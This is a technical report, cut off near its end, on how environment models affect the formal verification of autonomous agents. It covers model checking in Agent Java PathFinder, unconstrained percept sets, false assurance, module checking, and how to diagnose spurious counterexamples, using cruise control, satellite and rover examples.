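# Unconstrained and constrained environment models in the verification of agents

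## Verifying an agent and why its surroundings must be modelled

In the formal verification of autonomous agents, an environment model describes everything outside the agent, and engineers use it to supply the agent's inputs during checking. An autonomous agent is a program that decides for itself what to do, such as the decision-making part of a driverless car, a satellite or a rescue robot. To prove that the agent behaves properly, engineers have to state which inputs it may receive. An unconstrained environment model allows any combination of inputs at any time. A constrained model leaves out combinations or sequences that are assumed never to occur, such as a driver pressing the brake and the accelerator together. Leaving them out reduces the computation needed and prevents a sound agent from failing the check because of situations that cannot arise. However, the proof then depends on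 the assumption, and does not cover what the agent does if a driver presses both pedals.

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, describe verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Testing is the usual method for ordinary software, but they point out that autonomous systems meet too wide a variety of situations for exhaustive testing to be the main method. Formal verification gives a mathematical argument that covers all behaviours of the system, or of a simplified model of it, rather than a sample of them.

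### Model checking

Model checking is the formal technique that researchers use most for agents. A model checker starts from a description that determines every possible execution, or run, of a system, where each run is a sequence of states. Wherever the system could take more than one action or receive more than one input, the run splits, and the tool follows one branch, then backs up and follows the next. It checks every run against a requirement that the engineer has written in logic. If all the runs satisfy the requirement, the engineer has a proof. If a run violates it, the tool returns that run as a counterexample, which the engineer can step through to see how the failure happened.

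The requirements concern change over time, so engineers write them in temporal logic, where a statement such as "it is raining" can be true at one moment and false at the next. They mainly use two operators. The formula □p ("always p") is true of a run if p holds in every state from now on, and ◇p ("eventually p") is true if p holds in at least one state, now or later. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, took an "always" requirement for a pilotless aircraft from the Rules of the Air: at all times, if the agent believes that the aircraft is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance to taxi. For "eventually", *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the requirement that an agent will eventually believe that it has reached its goal location.

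A finite run can refute the taxiing rule by reaching a state in which the agent believes that it is taxiing but does not believe that it has clearance. Only an infinite run can refute the claim that the agent will eventually believe that it has arrived, because after any finite run the agent might still form that belief. The counterexample in this case contains a loop, since the checker deals with a finite number of states and an infinite run must return to one it has already visited.

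### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

The continuous motion of a vehicle has far too many states for a search of this kind, but the high-level decisions about that motion may have few enough. The agents in this line of work follow the belief–desire–intention model. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The programmer also writes plans, each with a condition for its use. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, an agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food. Its plan is to set a goal of getting to the shop, buy food, set a goal of getting home, eat, and add the belief that it has eaten.

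"Belief" is a technical term here and does not imply that the program has a mental life. The agent believes a fact f, written B f, when f follows from the entries in its belief base under the rules of its programming language. The scheme is older than today's language models, but *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies it to agents built on them, with beliefs corresponding to world state and memory, and intentions to structured plans and queued tool calls.

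Sensors produce numbers, but an agent of this kind rarely bases its decisions on them directly. Instead, other components alert it when a value crosses a threshold. A percept is a true-or-false fact that reaches the agent in this way (several of the papers say "environmental predicate"). In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), a component called an abstraction engine does the conversion, and might turn a measured speed into the percept "at the speed limit". The agent in that paper repeatedly polls for percepts, turns them into beliefs, forms intentions from any new beliefs, selects an intention, finds a plan that matches it and carries out one step of the plan.

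New information can therefore arrive halfway through a plan. Fisher and colleagues found a bug caused by this in a satellite controller when an attempted proof failed. A broken fuel line can knock the satellite off its path, and the agent must then repair the fault and work out a way back. If a request to move somewhere else came in during the repair, the agent could try to send the satellite to two places at once.

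Proofs in this tradition are about the agent's choices, not their effects in the world. A conventional safety requirement has the form □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) replace it with □B¬bad, which requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. They argue that nobody can be certain what an action will bring about, because nobody has an exact model of the real world, whereas the program has a finite set of choices. The resulting guarantee is narrower. For example, one of their rules allows a rescue robot to leave an area only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. If its sensors miss someone under the rubble and it leaves believing the area is empty, it has still followed the rule.

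Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does the checking. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues presented it in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* as an extension of Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. The programmer writes the agent in an agent language, which in most of these studies is Gwendolen. A Java interpreter for that language executes the program. The interpreter runs on a special virtual machine, which records the points where execution could have gone another way so that it can return to them and try the alternatives. At each state the checker can look up the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and latest action.

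Standard model checking works on a model of the program, which may differ from the program itself. AJPF checks the code that the agent will run in operation. It does so off-line, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* points out, so the check does not slow the working agent down. However, Dennis and colleagues describe checking actual programs as typically much slower than standard model checking. Every extra input that the environment model allows adds to the checking time.

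### An obstacle and a path

Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later paper than the 2013 article of the same name, gives the smallest worked example. An agent controls a machine that can follow a path or stop. It receives two percepts, "obstacle" and "path", and has two plans: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is one. The requirement is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. Each percept can be present or absent, which gives four cases, and the agent's behaviour in them depends on which plan has priority.

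| Percepts | Stop plan has priority | Path plan has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No plan applies | No plan applies |
| Obstacle only | Stops | Stops |
| Path only | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| Obstacle and path | Stops | Follows the path, against the requirement |

An engineer who tested the plans one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each works on its own. In two of the cases there is no obstacle, so the requirement holds whatever the agent does. Only the last case distinguishes the correct program from the faulty one. A model checker reaches that case because it tries all four, and it returns the failing run as the counterexample. Dennis reports that mistakes about what to do when several things happen at once are typical of the errors this method detects. They are also the errors most likely to be missed because of the choice of environment model, since assuming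 that two percepts never arrive together removes the one case that would reveal them.

### What supplies the percepts

The two plans determine what the agent does when a percept arrives, but not which percepts arrive or in what order. On a real machine, that depends on the cameras, the software that interprets their images, and the street itself. AJPF cannot run any of these, because Java PathFinder accepts only Java. Dennis observes that a working robot combines components in several programming languages, and that its behaviour ultimately depends on the real world. For the check, engineers therefore replace all of this with Java code that gives the agent a set of percepts each time it acts or waits. This code is the environment model. A tool that accepted more languages would still need a model of the street, which is not software.

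Checking an agent's choices requires a model of its inputs, though not of the effects of its actions. Dennis and colleagues count needing no model of the "real world" as an advantage of this approach, but they acknowledge that outside information triggers parts of the agent's reasoning, so the checker has to provide it. They have the checker provide every possible combination of inputs, which is itself the most permissive environment model available.

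Whether an agent meets an "eventually" requirement can depend on the environment model as well as the agent's program. Suppose that a robot must eventually believe it has arrived, and that it forms this belief only when it receives a particular percept. The program will fail, however good it is, if the model can withhold the percept forever, but it may pass if the model always delivers the percept eventually. The result therefore applies to the real machine only as far as the model fits the actual environment. Ferrando and colleagues write that the guarantee lapses if that environment falls outside the model. Leahy and colleagues see a harder limit, which is that nobody can model unknown aspects of the environment, so designers have to rely on their expectations of what could happen.

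### Four outcomes of a check

A check passes or fails, and the property being checked is separately true or false in the world. A property is "true in the world" if it holds on every run the agent can have in its real surroundings.

| | Property true in the world | Property false in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passed** | Correct pass | False assurance |
| **Check failed** | False negative | Correct failure |

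The obstacle-and-path agent with the wrong priority can fall into any of the four cells without any change to its program. If an obstacle always hides the path from the machine's camera, the two percepts never arrive together, and the agent stops for every obstacle it detects. A check that includes the combination still fails the agent, which is a false negative, while a check that omits the combination correctly passes it. If the machine has a second camera that can see the path beyond the obstacle, the agent will drive on. A check that includes the combination then catches the fault, while a check that omits it passes the agent and gives the engineers false assurance.

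W is the set of runs that the agent can have in the world, and E is the set that it has in the environment model. The check passes if every run in E satisfies the property, and the property is true in the world if every run in W satisfies it. A false negative therefore requires a run that violates the property and is in E but not in W, and false assurance requires a violating run that is in W but not in E. This assumes that the tool works and that the formula expresses what the engineers meant. Adding runs to the model risks a false negative, and removing them risks false assurance.

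False assurance is more serious than a false negative, because it can lead people to deploy a faulty agent, while a false negative wastes an engineer's time on a fault that does not exist. Frequent false alarms of this kind are still a problem. According to *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024), catching every possible error matters more for critical systems, but a practical bug-finding tool needs to keep false alarms few, or developers will stop taking its results seriously.

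The names cause confusion. Dennis and colleagues use "false negative" for failures that come from over-approximation, where the model contains every real behaviour and possibly some that are not real. In one of their cases, the engineers model the physics of the system in detail but simplify the agent to an arbitrary choice among all possible decisions. The check then fails on a decision that the real agent would have vetoed. "Negative" here refers to the verdict that the property does not hold.

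Much of software engineering uses these terms the opposite way. A tool that searches code for bugs gives a positive result when it reports one. In *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker*, an error reported in correct code is therefore a false positive, and a bug that the tool misses is a false negative. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) and *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) use the same convention. The 2018 paper attributes false positives to over-approximation, which Dennis and colleagues give as the cause of false negatives. The same term can thus mean a false alarm in one paper and a missed fault in another. Bertrand Meyer, in Communications of the ACM, considers it a bad sign when people discussing program analysis start to use such terms at all.

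This report follows the terminology used in work on agents. A false negative is a failed check on an agent that satisfies the property in the real world. It corresponds to what bug-finding papers call a false positive or a false alarm. False assurance is a passed check on an agent that can violate the property in the real world. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis, uses the term more broadly for misleading results from several stages of the verification process, with the environment model as only one possible source.

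## Starting with an environment that allows every input

Removing runs from an environment model risks false assurance, so the cautious approach is to start with none removed. Dennis and colleagues do this, adding facts about the world only after the agent has passed verification.

### Listing the percepts and supplying every subset

The engineer first lists the percepts that can reach the agent. In the satellite controller that Dennis and colleagues checked, all sensor information went through the abstraction engine, so they could get the list from that component's code. The possible percepts were that the satellite was close to a certain position, that a certain thruster was broken, that a thruster was using a certain fuel line, and that a plan for reaching a position was ready. Another component generated the plan names at run time, so nobody could list them in advance. But the agent passed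 each name on without inspecting it, so a single placeholder could stand for all of them.

The engineer then writes a short Java method that runs whenever the agent acts or sleeps. It draws a random number and replaces the agent's current percepts with the subset that has that number. Each percept is either present or absent, so n percepts have 2ⁿ subsets (16 for 4 percepts, 256 for 8). In normal execution the draw produces one number, but AJPF branches at the draw and follows the run for each possible number in turn. In these papers, "random" percepts therefore means that the checker covers every subset, without using probabilities.

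The run branches again at the agent's next action. With four percepts there are 16 possible inputs at the first step, 256 sequences after two steps and 65,536 after four. The checker does not have to follow each sequence separately, because many lead to the same state. A state includes the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, the current percepts, and a record of how much of the requirement is still outstanding. If a car brakes, speeds up and brakes again, it may return to the same state it was in after first braking. If it does, the checker abandons the branch, because it has already explored what can happen from that state. The size of the search therefore depends on the number of distinct states, which is usually far smaller than the number of input sequences.

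The number of states still grows quickly. Three of the satellite checks by Dennis and colleagues give an idea of the cost:

| Percepts supplied | Subsets at each step | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
| 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The three checks had different requirements, so the percepts do not account for all of the growth. Between the second and third checks, the number of subsets grew 16-fold, while the number of states grew less than 6-fold.

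### The cruise control agent

Much of the work on environment models uses the same example, an agent that controls the speed of a car on a motorway. It has four percepts: "safe" (it is safe to accelerate), "at_speed_limit", "driver_brakes" and "driver_accelerates". Its initial goal is to be at the speed limit. A rule in the program lets it accelerate on its own initiative only if it believes "safe" and believes that the driver is using neither pedal, which is the case in 2 of the 16 subsets. Ferrando and colleagues give its plans, which in outline are:

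| Event | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the goal of being at the speed limit | It may accelerate, and is neither accelerating nor at the limit | Accelerate |
| The agent has that goal | It is not safe, the driver is using a pedal, or the car is already accelerating | Wait for this to change |
| "at_speed_limit" arrives | It may accelerate | Maintain speed |
| "at_speed_limit" disappears | None | Adopt the goal again |
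| "safe" disappears | The driver is not braking and the car is not already braking | Brake |
| "driver_accelerates" arrives | It is safe, the driver is not braking and the car is not already accelerating | Accelerate |
| "driver_brakes" arrives | The car is not already braking | Brake |

When the agent brakes or accelerates, it gives itself the belief "braking" or "accelerating". These beliefs record what the agent is doing and do not come from the sensors. In 4 of the 16 subsets, the driver is pressing both pedals. The plan for "driver_accelerates" requires that the driver is not braking, so it does not apply in those cases and the brake has priority. If the programmer had forgotten that condition, the mistake could show up only in those four subsets.

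The requirement that the researchers check most often is known as P1:

□(B safe → □◇(B safe ∨ B braking))

□◇p means that however far a run has gone, p will be true again at some point. P1 therefore requires that once the car has believed that it is safe, it never gets permanently stuck believing neither that it is safe nor that it is braking. The program satisfies P1 because when the agent loses the belief "safe", it brakes if the car is not already braking, and every plan that removes the belief "braking" requires "safe".

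P1 opens with the condition "B safe →" because the agent brakes when "safe" disappears. A car that never has this percept cannot lose it, so it may never brake. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, would have preferred to make the car start in a safe state, but they kept the condition to avoid complicating the example. P1 is quite a weak requirement because it sets no deadline for braking, and a "safe" percept that switched on and off forever would satisfy it even if the agent never braked.

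In the 2018 experiment, AJPF explored 4,906 states and took 32 minutes 17 seconds to prove P1 in a hand-written unconstrained environment. An equivalent environment, generated automatically from a formal description, also produced 4,906 states and took 30 minutes 37 seconds, which suggests that the generator worked as intended. In 2021, Ferrando and colleagues reported 7,378 states and 12 minutes 7 seconds for the same requirement. That is about ten states per second, compared with two and a half in 2018, so the figures are useful mainly for comparison with the shorter, constrained runs in the same paper. Both state counts are far below the 65,536 input sequences possible in four steps, yet the proofs cover runs of any length.

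### Why a pass carries over to the world

As before, W is the set of runs in the world and E is the set in the model. The same program runs in both, so any difference between the two sets comes from the percepts. If the model can produce every sequence of percepts that the world can, then every run in W is also in E. A pass means that every run in E satisfies the requirement, and it follows that every run in W satisfies it too:

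If W ⊆ E, and every run in E satisfies φ, then every run in W satisfies φ.

An unconstrained model contains every sequence of the listed percepts, so it must contain the real ones (W ⊆ E). With a more selective model, engineers would have to study the world to find out whether this is true. The proof of P1 with the unconstrained model holds on an empty road, in heavy traffic, and even if a faulty sensor reports that the driver is pressing both pedals. A failed check may still be a false negative, because the model may also contain sequences that never occur in the real world.

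Kupferman and Vardi give a general version of this result in *Module Checking Revisited*. They define the maximal environment as the one that leaves open every choice the system does not make itself. If a requirement has to hold on all runs and the system satisfies it in the maximal environment, the system also satisfies it in every other environment.

### Claims that something is possible

The argument fails for requirements that a certain run exists. Kupferman and Vardi's *Module Checking* gives the example of a drinks machine that boils water, asks the customer to choose between tea and coffee, and serves the chosen drink. In the branching-time logic CTL, the requirement that it is always possible for the machine to eventually serve tea is written AG EF tea, which means that from every state the machine can reach, at least one continuation leads to tea. An ordinary model checker finds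 that this is true, since choosing tea is one of the branches. But if all the customers want coffee, the machine will never serve tea. The requirement then fails because the real environment lacks a choice that the model includes.

The solution is called module checking. All possible runs of the machine form an infinite tree, which branches wherever there is a choice. A particular set of customers corresponds to cutting off some branches at the points where a customer chooses, always leaving at least one at each point. The machine passes only if the formula is true in every tree that such cuts can produce. It fails the tea requirement because one of these trees has no tea in it.

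Module checking can take much more time than model checking. In *Module checking*, Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2001) prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, so the time needed can grow exponentially, whereas ordinary CTL model checking takes linear time. They also prove that the two problems coincide for linear-time requirements, which concern each run separately. Simple possibility claims like the one about tea are easier than the general case, and existing tools need little adjustment to handle them. Module checking takes even longer if the environment cannot see everything inside the system. Kupferman and Vardi give the example of customers at a sandwich machine who cannot see whether the ham is fresh, so their choices must be the same in either case. The time needed then becomes exponential in the size of the system as well as the formula. Later researchers extended module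 checking to systems of several agents, and *Module checking of pushdown multi-agent systems* (2020) extends that version to pushdown systems, which have a stack of unlimited size as memory.

AJPF's requirements are linear-time, so an engineer cannot write the tea formula in it, but they can still make the same mistake by misreading a counterexample. Suppose an engineer checks that the cruise control agent never believes it is at the speed limit, and the check fails. The engineer cannot conclude from this that the car can reach the limit, because the failure shows only that the model can supply "at_speed_limit", which a car in permanent traffic might never receive.

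### Inputs that are not on the list

"Every input" means every combination of the percepts that the modeller has listed. The satellite study had up to eight position names and three thrusters. Including all of them would give at least 19 percepts, and so more than 500,000 possible combinations at each step, even without the fuel lines. Dennis and colleagues therefore limited the possibilities in most of their experiments. For one requirement about recovering from a broken thruster, they let only thruster x break, because the check became too large to finish in a reasonable time if y and z could break too. The successful check therefore doesn't cover a satellite whose y thruster fails. The paper lists the percepts included in each check, so readers can see what was left out.

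Messages between satellites raised a similar problem. The messages an agent might receive were identified by reading the other agents' programs, which leaves out corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents. The percepts were also chosen by hand, and the paper suggests automating this step so that nothing is overlooked.

The satellite model also restricts the timing of percepts. They change only when the agent acts, because the researchers treat reasoning as instantaneous and action as taking time. The model therefore can't represent a warning that arrives while the agent is choosing between two plans. Even the unconstrained environment includes the assumption that nothing relevant changes while the agent is thinking.

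A longer list of percepts is not always better. None of the cruise control agent's plans refers to pedestrians, so adding a "pedestrian" percept would slow the check without affecting the agent's choices. If the car should stop for pedestrians, the fault is in the program and its requirements. Omitting a percept is dangerous when the program does respond to it, because the check then never exercises some of the program's plans.

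### Requirements about belief

In an unconstrained environment, the checker can supply the percept "safe" at any moment, and the model contains no road or other cars that could make it true or false. The requirement that the car never hits anything therefore cannot even be stated. This is one reason researchers in this tradition write requirements about what the agent believes and chooses.

Fisher and colleagues give a general form for such requirements:

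B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ would eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. The same approach applies to a satellite that is supposed to stay on a particular path. Verification cannot prove that the satellite always believes it is on the path, because something might knock it off, but it can prove that if the satellite believes it has left the path, it will form the intention to return. This holds no matter how often the satellite receives input that it is off course.

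Fisher and colleagues defend the approach partly because there is no exact model of the world, and partly by comparing agents with people. We generally consider a person's behaviour safe if they competently made the safest choice they could see, given the information they had. When authorities certify an aircraft, they usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe, but we can check whether an agent will. Fisher and colleagues also consider it worse for a robot to cause danger knowingly than by accident, and a proof about the robot's beliefs rules out its doing so knowingly.

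It does not rule out the second kind of accident, and a passenger may not care which kind it was. Fisher and colleagues accept that somebody must also analyse how accurate the agent's beliefs are, but treat this as a separate task. Dennis and colleagues explain the formula □B¬bad as meaning that the agent never believes that something bad happens. The formula is stronger than that, because it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad happens. An agent with no belief either way satisfies the explanation but violates the formula. Under the weaker requirement, an agent could pass because it has no way of detecting danger.

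### Adding facts about the world afterwards

Dennis and colleagues use deduction to move from claims about the agent's beliefs to claims about the world. Model checking establishes that the agent has some property φ. Engineers then take a fact ψ about the world, which they have assumed or established by other means, and deduce what follows from φ and ψ together.

Their main example is the robot that searches for a survivor after a disaster. At each step, the checker supplies both possibilities: the robot sees a human, or it does not. On a grid of three squares by three, AJPF proved the following:

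□¬B human ⇒ (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

If the robot never believes that it sees a human, then for each of the nine squares there will be a time when it believes it is there. This is entirely about the robot's beliefs. The researchers wanted to prove that the robot will actually find the survivor, which they call found_human: the robot believes that it sees the human, and the two are in the same square. They need three premises:

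- Correct sensors: at all times, the robot believes that it sees the human if and only if they are in the same square.
- Correct movement: at all times, the robot believes that it is in a given square if and only if it is in that square.
- The human stays in one square.

Suppose that at some point the robot believes it sees the human. Because its sensors are correct, the robot and the human are in the same square, and found_human is true. Now suppose that it never believes this. By the model-checked result, it will at some point believe that it is in the human's square. Because its movement is correct, it really is there, and the human has not moved. But then correct sensors would make it believe that it sees the human, which contradicts the supposition. The robot therefore always finds the human. Dennis and colleagues also confirmed this for the three-by-three grid with an automatic theorem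 prover.

The first case of the proof requires sensors that give no false alarms, and the second requires sensors that never miss anyone. If the sensors cannot detect a survivor under rubble, the second case fails and the robot may search every square without finding anyone. The proof also fails if the survivor can move, since they might walk into a square that the robot has already searched. In both situations, the model-checked result about the robot's beliefs is still true.

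Dennis and colleagues value this method because it keeps the assumptions visible. If they had built correct sensors into the environment's Java code, a reader would have to study the code to find out what the proof depended on. The method also saves work, because engineers who revise their beliefs about the sensors have to redo only the deduction, not the model check. Premises like "the sensors are always correct" are unlikely to be strictly true of any real machine, and the researchers hope to replace them with probabilities, such as sensor data being correct 98% of the time.

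Dennis and colleagues also used an earlier version of the cruise control agent to connect their method with a proof about moving cars. Loos and colleagues had proved that cars avoid collisions if they follow certain rules, including accelerating only when the car in front is a safe distance away. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes "safe". If another component calculates "safe" correctly, the agent follows that rule. However, the collision proof also requires the car behind to react within a fixed time and brake if the gap is too small, and the formula about accelerating does not cover these requirements.

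This kind of deduction works only for a property that the agent already satisfies in the unconstrained environment. If the agent fails there, the engineer gets a counterexample and has to work out whether its inputs could ever occur in the real world.

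## Telling a spurious counterexample from a real fault

A counterexample is spurious if it depends on inputs that the real world cannot produce. The checker cannot detect this because it has access only to E, the runs of the environment model, so somebody who knows the machine has to examine the counterexample.

### Where spurious counterexamples come from

The simplest cause of a spurious counterexample is a combination of percepts that cannot occur together, such as a driver pressing both the brake and the accelerator. Ferrando and colleagues give another example in their second case study, a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover. The rover has a camera on a mast, and an unconstrained environment can supply the percepts "mast open" and "mast closed" at the same time.

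Percepts can also arrive in an impossible order. The same rover waits for its arm, mast and wheels to report that they are ready before it starts its patrol, and it receives the percept "movement completed" each time it finishes a movement. An unconstrained environment can deliver "movement completed" before the wheels are ready. The agent believes from the outset that it is on the first turn of its patrol, and while it believes this, "movement completed" causes it to order the wheels forward. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes a proof that a simulated Curiosity selects no action until its arm, mast and wheels have been initialised. Ferrando and colleagues' program would fail that requirement in an unconstrained environment. The failure is spurious if only a finished movement can generate "movement completed", but real if, for example, an old message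 can survive a restart.

Some strange orders of events can occur in practice. Dennis and colleagues checked their satellite controller and found that it had no suitable plan if a thruster was reported broken after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre, or if a repaired thruster broke again. They added plans for both problems, which simulation and testing had missed.

A third cause is that actions may never have their effects. Dennis notes that the unconstrained environment assumes nothing about what an agent's actions do to the world. The rover can order its mast to open and still receive "mast closed" every time. Dennis and colleagues see some value in this, because the random percepts cover actions that fail as well as actions that succeed. A single failure is realistic, and Ferrando and colleagues point out that a technical fault could stop the mast from opening on a real mission. But no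 program can guarantee a requirement that depends on the results of its actions if the percepts may never reflect its commands. For example, the rover is required to meet the condition that if it is patrolling point a with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually believe that it is patrolling point b with its mast closed and its arm open.

Finally, a requirement that something eventually happens can fail because the environment model allows runs in which a necessary input never arrives. Each step of such a run may be plausible, and only the endless repetition is unrealistic. Dennis and colleagues describe a robot that lifts rubble off a survivor until its sensors report that the area is clear. They could not prove that the robot will eventually believe the survivor is free, because the checker includes runs in which that report never arrives. Instead, they proved that if the robot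 believes there is a survivor at some position, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe that they are free.

For the satellite, they wrote the world's cooperation into the requirement:

(PlanningSucceeds ∧ PlanExecutionSucceeds) ⇒ ◇B maintaining(middle)

PlanningSucceeds means whenever the agent requests a plan for reaching its position, it eventually believes it has one. PlanExecutionSucceeds means whenever the agent executes a plan, it eventually believes it has reached the position. If both are true, the agent will eventually believe it is maintaining its place in the middle of the formation. The environment can still withhold plans forever, but those runs no longer count as violations. Similarly, because of the opening condition of P1, runs in which a car never believes it is safe don't count as violations.

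### A camera mast

This constructed example uses a simpler rover than the one above. The rover's only plan is to take a photograph when it believes its mast is open. The requirement is that it never takes a photograph while it believes the mast is closed. Its only percepts are "open" and "closed", so the unconstrained environment has four possible inputs: neither percept, "open" alone, "closed" alone, or both. The rover meets the requirement unless it receives both percepts, in which case it forms both beliefs and takes a photograph. The checker returns this run as a counterexample.

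A mast cannot be open and closed at once, so the counterexample looks spurious. However, the agent's percepts come from sensors and software, which can be wrong about the mast. Dennis and colleagues raise this problem for the cruise control agent. They note that it is debatable whether a driver using both pedals is really an over-approximation, since a faulty sensor could send contradictory information. For the rover, the answer depends on how the machine produces its percepts:

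| Source of the percepts | Can both be present? | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect report of the mast's position | No | Spurious |
| One angle sensor, whose reading the software converts into either "open" or "closed" | Only if the software has a bug | Spurious if the software is correct |
| Two switches, one at each end of the mast's travel | Yes, if a switch sticks | Real |
| Software that adds "open" before it removes "closed" | Yes, briefly | Real if the agent can act in between |

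The case in the last row can occur even when the hardware works. In Ferrando and colleagues' system, the abstraction engine adds and removes beliefs in separate operations, so their order can matter.

A real counterexample does not necessarily mean the rover will come to harm. If the "closed" switch sticks, the mast is open and the photograph is fine, even though the agent has broken the rule. If the "open" switch sticks, the rover tries to take a photograph with its mast down. The requirement concerns the agent's beliefs, which are the same in both cases.

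The engineer could avoid the question by changing the plan so that the rover takes a photograph only if it believes that the mast is open and does not believe that it is closed. The program then passes in the unconstrained environment, with no assumption about sensors. But a rover whose "closed" switch sticks will never take another photograph, even though its mast and camera work. The checker cannot determine whether the change is an improvement, because that depends on the mission.

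### Reading a counterexample

An engineer can diagnose a counterexample in four steps.

The first step is to isolate the inputs that cause the failure. The checker returns a whole run, including beliefs, goals and actions, and many of the percepts in it may be irrelevant. If the rover also has percepts for its arm, for example, the engineer can remove these from the run one at a time and see whether the rover still breaks the rule. AJPF helps with this because it can replay the input choices that led to a counterexample. If the run ends in a loop, the engineer should separate the loop from the steps leading up to it, since the loop shows which inputs the environment never supplies.

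The engineer next asks whether each of the remaining inputs can occur, considering the combination of percepts at each moment, their order, the effects of the agent's actions and anything that never arrives. For each of these, the engineer checks separately whether the world could behave this way, whether a faulty sensor could report it, and whether the intervening software could produce it. Someone who considers only the world will dismiss the rover's counterexample too early. A counterexample is not spurious just because its input is unlikely, since the requirement has to hold on every run.

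The engineer can then try to reproduce the failure in a simulator or on test hardware. In the satellite work by Dennis and colleagues, a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures at chosen points in the simulation, and people could push a satellite off course on the physical test rig. If the failure appears without anyone forcing the percepts, the engineer has good evidence that it is real. If it does not appear, the evidence that it is spurious is much weaker, because a simulator is also an environment model and may leave out the fault that matters. For example, a simulator that models two switches as perfect will never show them contradicting each other. A simulation also cannot run forever, so when a counterexample depends on a percept never arriving, the simulation can only show that it has not arrived yet.

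If the counterexample still seems spurious, the last step is to find the weakest assumption that excludes it, meaning the one that removes the fewest other runs. For the rover, "the mast is never reported open and closed together" removes one of the four inputs. "The mast is never reported closed" also excludes the counterexample, but then the check no longer covers a rover with its mast down, and the requirement passes vacuously. "The mast always opens when ordered to" does not exclude the counterexample, because "closed" could still arrive alongside "open".

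In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry also recommend looking for the weakest assumptions that guarantee the requirement. They add that the system must be able to monitor these assumptions efficiently while it runs, and that people may need to understand them, so engineers may have to accept stronger ones. For the rover, it would be enough to assume that the percepts never conflict when it is about to take a photograph. The assumption that they never conflict is stronger, but it is easier to explain and does not depend on the details of the agent's program.

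The engineer then runs the check again, which may produce another counterexample with a different cause. Some tools automate this cycle of excluding a run and checking again. Any added assumption needs a justification beyond making the check pass. For instance, when Ferrando and colleagues altered the cruise control agent so that it always obeyed the driver, the counterexample relied on a driver who keeps accelerating when it is unsafe. Real drivers can do this, so an assumption that rules it out would not be justified.

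### Complete checkers

Some false results come from the checker itself. For example, a tool that estimates the outputs of a neural network may report a violation that no actual input would cause. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that avoids such errors. The agent is a neural network that chooses an action from the current state of the environment. The environment then moves to one of a finite number of next states, so a run can continue in more than one way.

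The method turns the agent, the environment and the negation of the requirement into a set of linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The constraints have a solution exactly when some run violates the requirement. The basic unit of the network outputs y = max(0, x), which is not linear, but the researchers can represent it without approximation. If x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, they add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and use four inequalities:

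y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

When δ is 1, these force y to equal x, and when δ is 0, they force y to equal 0.

Akintunde and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether it will eventually reach a given condition, so their tool checks a fixed number of steps. Within that limit the method is sound and complete, and they give the absence of false positives and false negatives as its main benefit. But this guarantee applies to runs in the environment model, E. If E contains a run that violates the specification but cannot happen in the real environment, a complete checker will still report it.

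Their own test case shows how much depends on the model. A collision avoidance system advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. Another aircraft is about 130 feet below, and the two will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. They must be more than 100 feet apart vertically after a given number of seconds. With the pilot's aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tool found a violation after three seconds. The system advised the pilot to climb each time, and the pilot accelerated upwards at a quarter of gravitational acceleration (g/4), but the vertical gap still shrank from 129 feet to 97.7.

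In the model, the other aircraft stays at the same height, so a counterexample is spurious if that aircraft's pilot would in fact descend to get out of the way. The environment is also restricted in ways that could hide a violation. The pilot who receives the advice always starts to follow it immediately, and three values replace the continuous range of possible accelerations. For the advice "do not descend", these are g/4, 7g/24 and g/3. When the aircraft was descending at 19.5 feet per second, it passed the check at every step up to six seconds, but that result does not cover a pilot who hesitates.

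### How often counterexamples are spurious

Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, measured the rate for short Python functions. The code that calls these functions is their environment, although they are not autonomous agents. A precondition states which arguments the caller may pass, so it is an environment assumption. If it is missing or too weak, a correct function can fail on an argument that no caller should pass.

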